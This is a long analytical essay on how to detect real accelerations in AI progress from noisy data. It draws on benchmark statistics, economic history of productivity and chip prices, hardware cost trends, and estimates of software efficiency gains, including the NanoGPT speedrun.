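| 12 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 7 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 9 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

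Reaching the threshold on average means passing it only about half the time, so a cautious analyst would wait somewhat longer. Waiting helps more than extra releases do. If models keep arriving at the same rate, doubling the period cuts the standard error by a factor of almost three, while doubling the number of models in a fixed period cuts it by a factor of only about 1.4. Doubling the release rate therefore shortens the wait by about a fifth.

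The calculation takes longer to detect a break than the running sum does because it allows for a jump in level as well as a new slope. If the analyst knew the old trend line and the break date exactly and could rule out a jump, the three releases in six months would give 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.8, but in practice nobody has that information.

Uncertainty about the old slope lengthens the wait further. Twelve earlier releases over two years would fix that slope to within 1.4 points a year, leaving too little uncertainty to matter much. But if the earlier record covers only six releases in one year, the old slope is as uncertain as the new one, and the 4.2 standard errors fall to 3.0. A short baseline can therefore hide a real acceleration. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of its measures, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, but it had only about a year of data from before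 reasoning models and so had little power to detect one.

The formula also assumes that scores scatter around a line. If progress is closer to a random walk, whose shocks are permanent, the standard error of the slope is roughly the yearly volatility divided by √*T*, so extra releases barely help. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish these two cases among the three main advances of the previous fifteen years, but these tests also need long records.

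### Traps in AI data

Charts of AI progress often include only models that set a record when they came out. This leaves out models with unlucky scores and keeps those with lucky ones, which later models must then beat. If the release rate is steady, this mostly shifts the trend line upward without making it steeper. With noise of 3 points, the best of two equally capable models will score 1.7 points above their true level on average, and the best of eight will score 4.3 above. If developers go from two releases a quarter to eight, the record therefore rises by 2.6 points although no model is any better. The trend looks steeper for as long as the release rate keeps growing.

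Records also hide slowdowns. If nothing beats the best model for eight months, a chart of records just has a gap at the end, which a fitted line ignores. Carrying the standing record forward day by day fills the gap, but it turns six releases in a year into 365 daily values that contain no more information than the six releases. Putting *n* = 365 into the formula would give 28 standard errors instead of 4.2. Epoch AI allowed for this when it tested its daily data by removing blocks covering 10% of the record rather than single days.

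Models from one developer are not independent evidence. A company may build three products on one base model, and all three inherit its strengths. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three together give barely more information about the level of progress than one would. A base model that happens to be unusually strong can look like a jump in the level of progress if every recent release is built on it, or like a steeper slope if it arrives halfway through the period. Analysts can guard against this by leaving out minor variants and checking whether the result holds when they remove a whole family of models.

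### The productivity acceleration of the 1990s

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a good historical test because its trend changed while economists were watching closely. It grew by nearly 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% a year until 1995, and by about 3% a year for the following decade. But quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. If the quarters were independent, it would take 28 of them, or seven years, for a change of 1.5 points to reach even two standard errors.

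In late 1995, Filardo's *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* examined an apparent acceleration in productivity. Standard tests found that the trend had steepened at the end of 1990, from 1.0% a year to 1.7%. But productivity normally rises fast after a recession, and the economy had just had one. Once Filardo allowed for this, the evidence weakened and depended on the latest three quarters. It disappeared when he used a better measure of output. The old measure valued computers at 1987 prices although they had become much cheaper, so booming computer sales inflated measured growth. Filardo concluded that the trend had not steepened. He was probably right about 1990, but the real acceleration began within about two years of his article.

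Forecasters were slow to recognize it. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected the long-run growth rates, in percent a year, that official and private forecasters expected at the start of each year.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
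| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Most of the revision came in 2000, about four years after growth picked up. Formal tests were no faster. With data up to 2003, a search for a single break in nonfarm productivity still gave a 10% chance of a false alarm, partly because the test allowed for only one break when growth had slowed and then sped up again.

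In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, showed how to detect a change in trend sooner by combining several data series. Growth theory implies that productivity, real hourly pay and consumption per hour worked should share a long-run trend. Each series has its own short-term noise, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be real. They added hours worked to help filter out the business cycle. In their model, the trend switches between a high and a low growth rate, and they estimate the probability that it is in the high-growth state.

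With productivity and hours alone, the probability of high growth was still about 0.5 with data to mid-2002. Adding pay and consumption would have raised it to 0.69 with data to the end of 1998, above 0.9 in early 1999 and above 0.95 by the end of that year. In hindsight, the model dates the switch to 1997 or early 1998. But the richer model also gave more false alarms. Its probability of high growth had reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, and fell back each time, so the 0.69 at the end of 1998 was within the range of earlier false alarms.

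These estimates used revised data that nobody had at the time. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, from 2006, Kahn and Rich repeated the exercise with the figures available each August. The probability rose clearly in 1998, and the signal was nearly conclusive in 1999. Most economists accepted the change only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing fairly strongly. Adding share prices to the model did not help, because they were too volatile. The method still benefited from hindsight, since Kahn and Rich built it after the acceleration they tested it on.

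The model's next test shows how hard it is to judge a break in real time. From mid-2005 the model showed signs of a return to slow growth. Revised pay figures then removed the signal, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called it a brief false alarm, putting the probability of slow growth below 5%. But the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which Kahn and Rich co-wrote, dates the next slowdown to 2005, so the alarm had been right.

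Revisions can also work in the other direction. The same article put the probability of a new high-growth period at 41% after official revisions and one new quarter of data, though the data had pointed to slow growth a few months earlier. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that conclusions about a slowdown in Canada since 1990 also varied considerably from year to year. Capability indices carry the same risk, because adding benchmarks and refitting the index can change the scores of old models.

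The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability that the United States is in a high-growth period at 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment workers use. The 1990s acceleration looked similarly uncertain when the bank's economists cut off their data at 1997.

### Forecasts that fail in many fields at once

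Kahn and Rich detected breaks sooner by combining series that share a trend but have separate noise. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes a "forecastability test" for AI that also checks whether different kinds of evidence agree. Under this test, AI remains in its normal regime as long as simple scaling models continue to predict performance. If these forecasts failed abruptly across domains, that would suggest a change of regime.

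Makrehchi does not say how many failures would be enough, but one can estimate how often several would happen by chance. Suppose forecasters publish 95% ranges for five measures. If the ranges were correct and the errors independent, three or more misses would happen by chance about once in 860 trials. In practice, they would happen much more often, because benchmark scores tend to rise together and forecasters often make their ranges too narrow. The test works best with measures that have little noise in common.

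Makrehchi presents such failures as support for the view that AI will bring a singularity, a rupture after which familiar trends no longer apply. But an ordinary change of slope would also make forecasts fail in many fields. The accuracy of forecasts made from updated trend lines is more informative. These forecasts should soon start to succeed if progress has moved to a steeper straight line, but they will keep falling short after each update if progress is curving upward.

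## What would a break in hardware progress look like?

AI chips improve quickly but in large steps. Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The estimate covers the chips companies bought each quarter, so widely sold chips count for more. Energy efficiency has improved almost as fast. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a 40% annual gain in leading chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly the same figure.

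Total computing power is growing much faster. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth in the installed total at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computation per watt, leading chips | 1.4× | 2 years |
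| Computing power of new chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total installed computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |

The last two rows also depend on budgets. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold, so the gain per dollar accounts for a little under half of the growth on a log scale.

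One can also split the growth in computing power into growth from more chips and growth from faster chips. Between 2019 and 2025, each raised the performance of the largest AI supercomputers 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But faster chips usually cost more, so the gain in speed overstates the gain in performance per dollar.

A chart of total computing power can show a sharp jump without a break in hardware progress, as in 2023. Sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold that year as companies rushed to buy more chips after the release of ChatGPT, while performance per dollar was growing at only 6% a year.

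### Eighteen flat months, then a doubling

Performance per dollar stayed nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Tests for a change of slope would probably find a break there, but the cause was an ordinary change of product. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began shipping its H100 in October 2022. The H100 and the closely related H200 brought in about 80% of its AI-chip revenue in 2023 and 2024. While most buyers chose these similar chips, the average could hardly improve. It rose as spending moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose GB300 delivers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the H100's 2025 price. Growth from this shift will end once the shift is complete.

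The next lull may already have begun. Epoch AI sees some signs, not statistically significant, that growth in computing power has slowed further. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

The range around the 49% estimate is 36% to 66%. This is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling 12 quarters as if they were independent, and quarters dominated by the same chip are not. An older Epoch AI survey found that the price-performance of AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. That is growth of 39% a year, which lies within the range, so there is no clear sign that hardware progress has sped up.

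Nvidia's last three generations arrived a little over two years apart, so confirming a faster trend over two new generations would take more than four years of sales data. Earlier evidence would have to come from further up the supply chain.

### From design to data centre

A new AI chip starts as a circuit design. As circuits shrank, the cost of an advanced design rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million ten years later, according to estimates cited in *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018). Lithography machines then use light to print the circuits on silicon wafers in a fabrication plant. Separate plants make the memory chips, and a packaging plant joins memory and processors into one module. The modules go to a data centre, which needs a large supply of electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

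A leap in one part of the hardware does little if another part lags. Chip memory has doubled only about every four years, while computing speed has doubled every 2.3 years, so a sudden jump in processor speed alone would leave many processors waiting for data.

The delays also give early warning of a break. Chipmakers introduced new lithography processes every two or three years from the late 1960s to 2005, and from the late 1980s Intel was selling processors made with each new process within about a year of its first use. A break that began in manufacturing would appear first in orders for new kinds of machines and in announcements of processes ahead of schedule, then in the specifications of new chips, and only later in average performance per dollar. Orders for more of the existing machines indicate that chipmakers plan to increase output, which doesn't require any improvement in the chips.

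Energy efficiency is a particularly useful early measure because manufacturers publish a chip's speed and power draw at launch, before anyone knows what large buyers will pay for it.

Announcements can also be false alarms. In 2005, Intel expected the industry to adopt larger wafers, 450 millimetres across, when it reached the 22-nanometre process. That process arrived in 2012, but by 2018 the industry still hadn't adopted the larger wafers, and Flamm considered it highly uncertain that it ever would.

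A break from trend in chip design could come with less warning, since it needs no new factory. But new number formats have still taken three to four years to spread widely. Chips designed with AI's help would face the same delays in factories and data centres as other chips.

### Signs of a real break, and what resembles them

A lasting acceleration in hardware should produce all the signs in the left column, but each sign has a look-alike that can produce a similar chart.

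| Sign of a real break | Look-alike |
|---|---|
| Gains at a fixed number format | A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic |
| Gains on real workloads | A specialised circuit that raises peak speed on one kind of operation |
| Gains at several makers | Buyers moving to a supplier with lower margins |
| Lower prices and lower energy use together | A cut in profit margins, or a shortage that moves rental prices |
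| Gains over more than one generation | One unusually good chip |

A chip's number format determines how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. The speedup is a real benefit if models still work well with less precision, but it can't continue for long. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 might double the speed each time, but leaves few bits to remove.

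Using fewer bits per number can greatly raise a chip's published speed. With each chip in its fastest format, Nvidia's GB300 (2025) performs about 800 times as many operations per second as its P100 (2016), which would be a gain of 2.1-fold a year. But the P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has four. Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying operations by the number of bits in each, which reduces the gain to about 200-fold. The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. Over nine years that is 49% a year, the same as the average rate since 2023.

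Counting bits is only a partial correction, because it assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed. If a maker adds circuits that run 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, the correction removes a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 1.5 still looks like general progress. Comparing chips in a fixed format avoids this problem but may measure something buyers no longer need. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H200 at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second and the newer Blackwell Ultra at 80 trillion, a gain of only 19%. AI mostly uses shorter formats, so the best comparison is at 8 or 16 bits, between chips that both support the format used.

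Specialised circuits can also cause a one-off jump. General 16-bit speed has grown by 36% a year, and tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, added a further gain when chipmakers introduced them. Neural networks benefit from that gain because they consist largely of such multiplications, but a chipmaker can introduce tensor cores only once.

A chip also reaches its peak speed only when it never waits for data. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, points out that AI agents reuse long records of their earlier steps, which the system has to store and move between chips. Their speed therefore depends on memory and networking as well as arithmetic. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems independently, combines two of the signs in one test by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents per megawatt of measured power a system can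 serve at an acceptable speed.

Real workloads can also improve faster than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 presumably includes better software for running models. Separating hardware gains from software gains would require running the same software on old and new chips.

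Profit margins can change the price of computation without any change in technology. Epoch AI assumes that the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the same chip therefore offered 25% more performance per dollar in 2025.

The choice of supplier matters even more. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 5.9 times an H100's performance per dollar, far more than the GB300, but Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make plus a supplier's margin, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's much higher margin. If a company that bought only GB300s could move half its spending to TPUs at Google's cost, its performance per dollar would rise by 76% without any improvement in the chips. Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to include the prices they pay, which could lower the TPU's measured performance per dollar even though the chip hadn't changed.

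A jump in performance per dollar without a similar jump in performance per watt is suspicious, because it could come from a cut in the seller's profit margin, which doesn't affect a chip's power draw. The comparison has to use the same number format throughout, because computing with shorter numbers saves both money and energy.

### Two breaks in the cost of computing

The longest record of computing costs contains two large accelerations. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, from early calculators to modern computers, by how fast they performed standard tasks. Its baseline is a person calculating by hand, and it links different tests together as machines became more capable.

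Nordhaus gives growth rates in logarithms. The table converts them into the yearly increase in computation per dollar.

| Period | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1% |
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

The best-fitting date for the first break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The change in slope is 6.8 standard errors, far above the stricter threshold for a date chosen by searching the data. The break also has most of the signs of a real one. It appeared in whole-machine performance, and it lasted as the industry moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then microprocessors. The second acceleration, which began in 1985 after a slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain, is almost as clear at 6.3 standard errors.

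AI chip performance is growing 49% a year, more slowly than that of ordinary computers from 1985 to 2006. The comparison is rough, since Nordhaus measured performance on tasks and Epoch AI uses peak speeds. Still, AI hardware progress could speed up a great deal without exceeding past rates.

### Falling chip prices in the 1990s

Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, then by 63% a year until 2001 and about 40% a year until 2004. Bai and Perron's tests for multiple breaks date the changes to spring 1994 and late 2001, both significant at the 5% level. DRAM prices show similar breaks, though the evidence for the second is weaker.

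Better manufacturing explains some of the speed-up. Each new generation of chipmaking shrinks the smallest features by about 30%, so a transistor, the basic switch in a circuit, takes up half the area. Flamm notes that a new generation came every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, halving a transistor's area every three years cuts its cost by 21% a year, and halving it every two years cuts it by 29%. That is far less than the change in processor prices.

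To separate technology from profit margins, one can write

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

and estimate both factors from company accounts. At the memory maker Micron, cost per transistor fell almost twice as fast after 1995 as before. But a swing in the markup, the ratio of price to cost, accounts for most of the faster fall in DRAM prices. At Intel, markups and transistor costs together explain only about a quarter of the speed-up. The rest probably reflects better designs, such as fast memory built into the processor, and customers who were willing to pay more for speed as they began to use the internet.

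The apparent slowdown in 2001 was mostly not technological. New lithography processes kept arriving about every two years, and Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips fell by a steady 35% or so a year from 1995 to 2005. But Intel's markup, which had fallen in the downturn, recovered. Prices therefore exaggerated a real acceleration and then falsely suggested a slowdown in technology, even though both breaks passed a formal test.

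### Faster clocks stop, transistors keep shrinking

For decades, smaller transistors were faster and used less power. Under a rule called Dennard scaling, reducing a transistor's length by 30% halves its area, lets it switch about 40% more often and halves its power use. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space without producing more heat.

This stopped working around 2003 and 2004. Higher clock rates, meaning more processing steps per second, began to need disproportionately more power, and ordinary cooling could not remove the heat. Clock rates stalled at Intel and other makers. Flamm found that the speed of Intel's desktop processors on standard integer tests grew by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third a year until 2004, and by only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The Soft Machines blog post *Economics after Moore’s Law* shows a similar bend in a longer series that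 starts in 1985.

This break had a physical cause, affected several makers, showed up in energy use and lasted for generations of chips. But transistors kept shrinking on the two-year schedule for another decade, and makers used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Programs whose work divides easily among cores could still speed up, while others gained much less. Anyone following only clock rates would have thought that hardware progress had ended, even though the trend in transistor density hadn't changed.

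Neural network computations can be split efficiently across many small processors, so AI suffered less than most software when clock speeds stopped rising. A break in general computing may therefore be a minor event for AI, and the reverse is also possible.

### The disputed stall after 2009

In the official US price index, microprocessor prices fell by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated that they actually fell by 42% a year.

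Byrne and colleagues traced much of the gap to a change in how Intel set prices. The official index followed the price of each model over time, which worked while Intel cut the price of older models as better ones arrived. During the 2000s, Intel began to hold a model's price nearly constant throughout its life. If a new model is twice as good as the old one and costs the same, buyers get twice as much for their money, but the index hardly changes because no single model has become cheaper. Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on a chip's characteristics and so accounts for better quality.

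Flamm disputes their result. His own hedonic index, which adjusts for features such as speed, memory and power use, fell by only about 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He also found slower progress in products that Intel did not make. From 2011 to 2016, memory prices fell at most half as fast as they had before. Chip designers complained that a new manufacturing process had made transistors more expensive. Nvidia and AMD skipped that process and went five years before moving their graphics chips to a new one.

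A 42% yearly fall in price means a dollar buys 72% more each year, whereas Flamm's speed tests improved by only 17% to 25% a year, depending on the type of calculation. Those tests ran one task at a time, so they captured little of the benefit of extra cores. The true rate was probably between the two estimates. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) looked at the cost of computation more broadly, including new types of chips and cloud services, and found that its decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. That date fits the slowdown in manufacturing better than 2009 does, because Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014 and the next generation took about four years.

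Intel's own figures did not settle whether the decline in transistor costs had slowed, because it published two conflicting versions. In 2012 it showed investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and by 18% more recently. In 2015 it presented a revised history in which the cost had fallen by only 12% to 18% a year over the same period and then faster, by 19%, with the newest process. Flamm thinks the figures changed because Intel had switched from counting the transistors on actual chips to a theoretical measure of how densely it could pack them.

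## What would a break in software progress look like?

Unlike a chip's speed and price, an algorithm's efficiency isn't published, so analysts usually work out how much of a model's improvement its extra training computation can explain and credit the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate total factor productivity. The remainder includes any errors in the other estimates. For example, an analyst who underestimates the size of a training run will credit software with gains that came from the uncounted computation.

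### How fast software improves

Ho and colleagues derived their sixfold yearly gain from a simple equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score and F is the number of operations in its training. The coefficient k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the software. Models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way should share b, so comparing them gives k. Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models per generation, and found an average k of 0.168. With that value, ten times the computation adds 0.39 to the score.

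Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. This has the same effect as multiplying computation by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The best score rose by 0.55 a year in total, so software accounted for a little over half of the gain.

The range around this estimate runs from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a software gain of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. The software estimate rises as k falls because less of the progress can be attributed to computation. Ho and colleagues could not say why Llama 3.1 differed so much.

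Other methods give different answers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard earlier study, covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least computation to date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates progress in running models rather than training them, using the fall in the price of achieving a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and offered a best guess for all stages of training.

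| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Models at the frontier of capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6× | 1–50× |
| Models with the best software of their time (Ho and colleagues) | 9× | 3–40× |
| Least computation to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | |
| Best guess for all training, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Running open models at a fixed score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

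In the table, estimated software progress rises from about threefold per year before 2023 to tenfold per year since. Progress may have sped up, but the studies used different methods and most of their ranges overlap.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, partly explains the high figures for catching up. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation helps a developer reach an existing level of capability with less computation, but it doesn't raise the highest level anyone has reached, so catching up can accelerate while the frontier advances at the same pace as before.

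Estimates of software progress from just two models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve fivefold every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

One can detect a change in the rate of software progress without knowing the rate itself. On a log scale, the yearly software gain is the yearly rise in b divided by k. If b rises by 0.3 a year until some date and by 0.6 a year afterwards, the pace of software progress has doubled, whether the original gain was fourfold or twentyfold a year. We don't need to know k for this comparison because it cancels, as long as it stayed the same over the whole period.

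### Training runs below 10^26 operations

The leading companies rarely disclose how much computation a model took to train, so outsiders have to guess F as well. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

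The limit is lower than many people expected. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company has not simply moved the computation to a later stage of training. But Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, and a reply in the same thread notes that its largest, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded the limit.

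If analysts thought a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and it really took 10^26, they underestimated its software efficiency by a factor of three. This doesn't affect their estimate of the yearly software gain if they also overestimated the previous model's computation threefold, but it does if the size of the error changed between the two models. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. An analyst who kept assuming that growth for a company that had stopped enlarging its runs would attribute too much progress to computation and could miss a real acceleration in software.

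Kaplan's statement is about where progress came from, and software could supply most of it every year without ever speeding up.

### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different. It suggests that better data or scale-dependent innovations, like the one in Davidson's example, may account for much of the gain.

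*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested the second explanation with very small models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). It first removed modern components from a Transformer one at a time and found that most contributed less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

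When LSTMs and Transformers were trained at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves gives a gap of about 77-fold at the training scale of 2017 and 352-fold at that of 2023.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided computation between a bigger model and more training text. They had followed a 2020 rule that favoured bigger models, but in 2022 the Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow together. The two rules give similar results in runs of the size used to derive the 2020 rule, but at the scale of 2023 runs, the newer rule cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. This change and the switch to Transformers together account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale.

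*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year. That growth alone raises a Transformer's measured efficiency compared with an LSTM about 1.63-fold a year. If developers doubled the pace of computation growth on a log scale, to about 17-fold a year, the apparent software gain would also double on a log scale, to 2.7-fold a year. A formal test could then find a clear break in software progress even though only spending had changed.

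Measured progress in software efficiency also depends on the reference method. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers shows exponential efficiency gains when compared with LSTMs, but only a constant twofold advantage, and so no progress, when compared with ordinary Transformers. A claim that software progress has sped up therefore needs a fixed reference method, preferably a recent one.

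Davidson proposes training the new methods at the old scale. In his invented example, where the year's gain was a little over threefold, the company trains the 2026 methods on only 10^25 operations, as in 2025. It finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result. So a 2.5-fold gain was available without a larger run, and the remaining factor of 1.3 appeared only at the larger scale. Davidson expects scale to inflate the measured gain only slightly in practice, because he thinks companies compare methods only months apart.

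The evidence for strong scale dependence is thin. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the conclusions about 2023 rest on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in published results and judged it negligible. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training computation, which better data can explain but scale cannot.

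Scale dependence can also hide a breakthrough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm gives no benefit until a developer has enough computation to exploit it. The break in progress could then come years after the invention that causes it.

### Four signs, and what else produces them

If software progress has sped up, developers should need much less computation than before to reach the same score. Larger training runs also raise scores, and they are often mistaken for better software. Plotting scores against computation instead of dates separates the two, because a larger run moves a model along the old line while better software lifts it above the line. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, so a larger training run cannot explain why Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a much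 higher capability score.

Better software should also help models of several sizes, since a method that helps only one model may just happen to suit it. But spending more computation on each answer can help models of many sizes too. GPT-5 can reason at length before it responds, whereas GPT-4.5 answers directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, at a substantially higher cost per answer. Learning to reason well is real software progress, but measuring it fairly requires comparing models that spend the same amount of computation on each question.

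A useful method should spread to other developers as researchers publish, change jobs and copy one another, but it may spread slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a company can keep its methods secret, and that those methods may work only with its own data and hardware. A gain at only one company could therefore be genuine, though a gain at several is better evidence.

Even that can mislead if all the developers train on material that resembles the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the older Llama 2 probably contains far more knowledge than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the varieties of internet spam. Nobody tests for such knowledge, so a developer who replaces that text with worked problems raises the model's test scores without any measured loss. Most users would prefer the newer model, so the gain is real,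 but it is narrower than a general improvement in learning.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check many kinds of task. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. An analyst who looked only at mathematics would have concluded that software was improving much faster than it appeared to be on the other tests. New questions that no developer has seen are the best protection against this mistake.

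Finally, a faster trend should bring several improvements in succession. A company that trains a new base model every two years may save up dozens of ideas and use them all at once. Its public record then shows little change for two years followed by a large jump, even if its researchers worked at a constant pace. Unless the company publishes results from the experiments in between, only later models can show whether progress has sped up.

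### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public series that avoids most of these problems. People compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and every entry has to reach a loss of 3.28 on the same text.

The speedrun record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, which is 31 times faster, or about 6.5-fold a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure only by coincidence, because the two measure different things. The speedrun excludes gains from better training data, and because it measures time, it counts tricks that keep the chips busier without saving any operations.

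Over those 22 months, 36 people set 77 records. METR graded each record by how original its idea was. Minor and moderate changes, such as updating a code library or adjusting a setting, made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. On a log scale, the smaller changes accounted for almost 90% of the gain, nearly the reverse of the result for LSTMs and Transformers. People still found deeper ideas throughout the period. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and record 58 used a new design for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to others.

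An informal Quandt-Andrews search finds the strongest break at record 12. Its contributor switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention, and made training 30% faster in one step. The fitted curve implies that a typical record at that stage would have made training about 7% faster.

Before the break at record 12, each doubling of the number of records cut the training time by about 43%, and afterwards by about 31%. The clearest break in the series is therefore a jump followed by a slowdown, probably because contributors had used up the easiest improvements. The search cannot show whether progress per month sped up or slowed down, because it measured progress by record number and the records came very unevenly over time.

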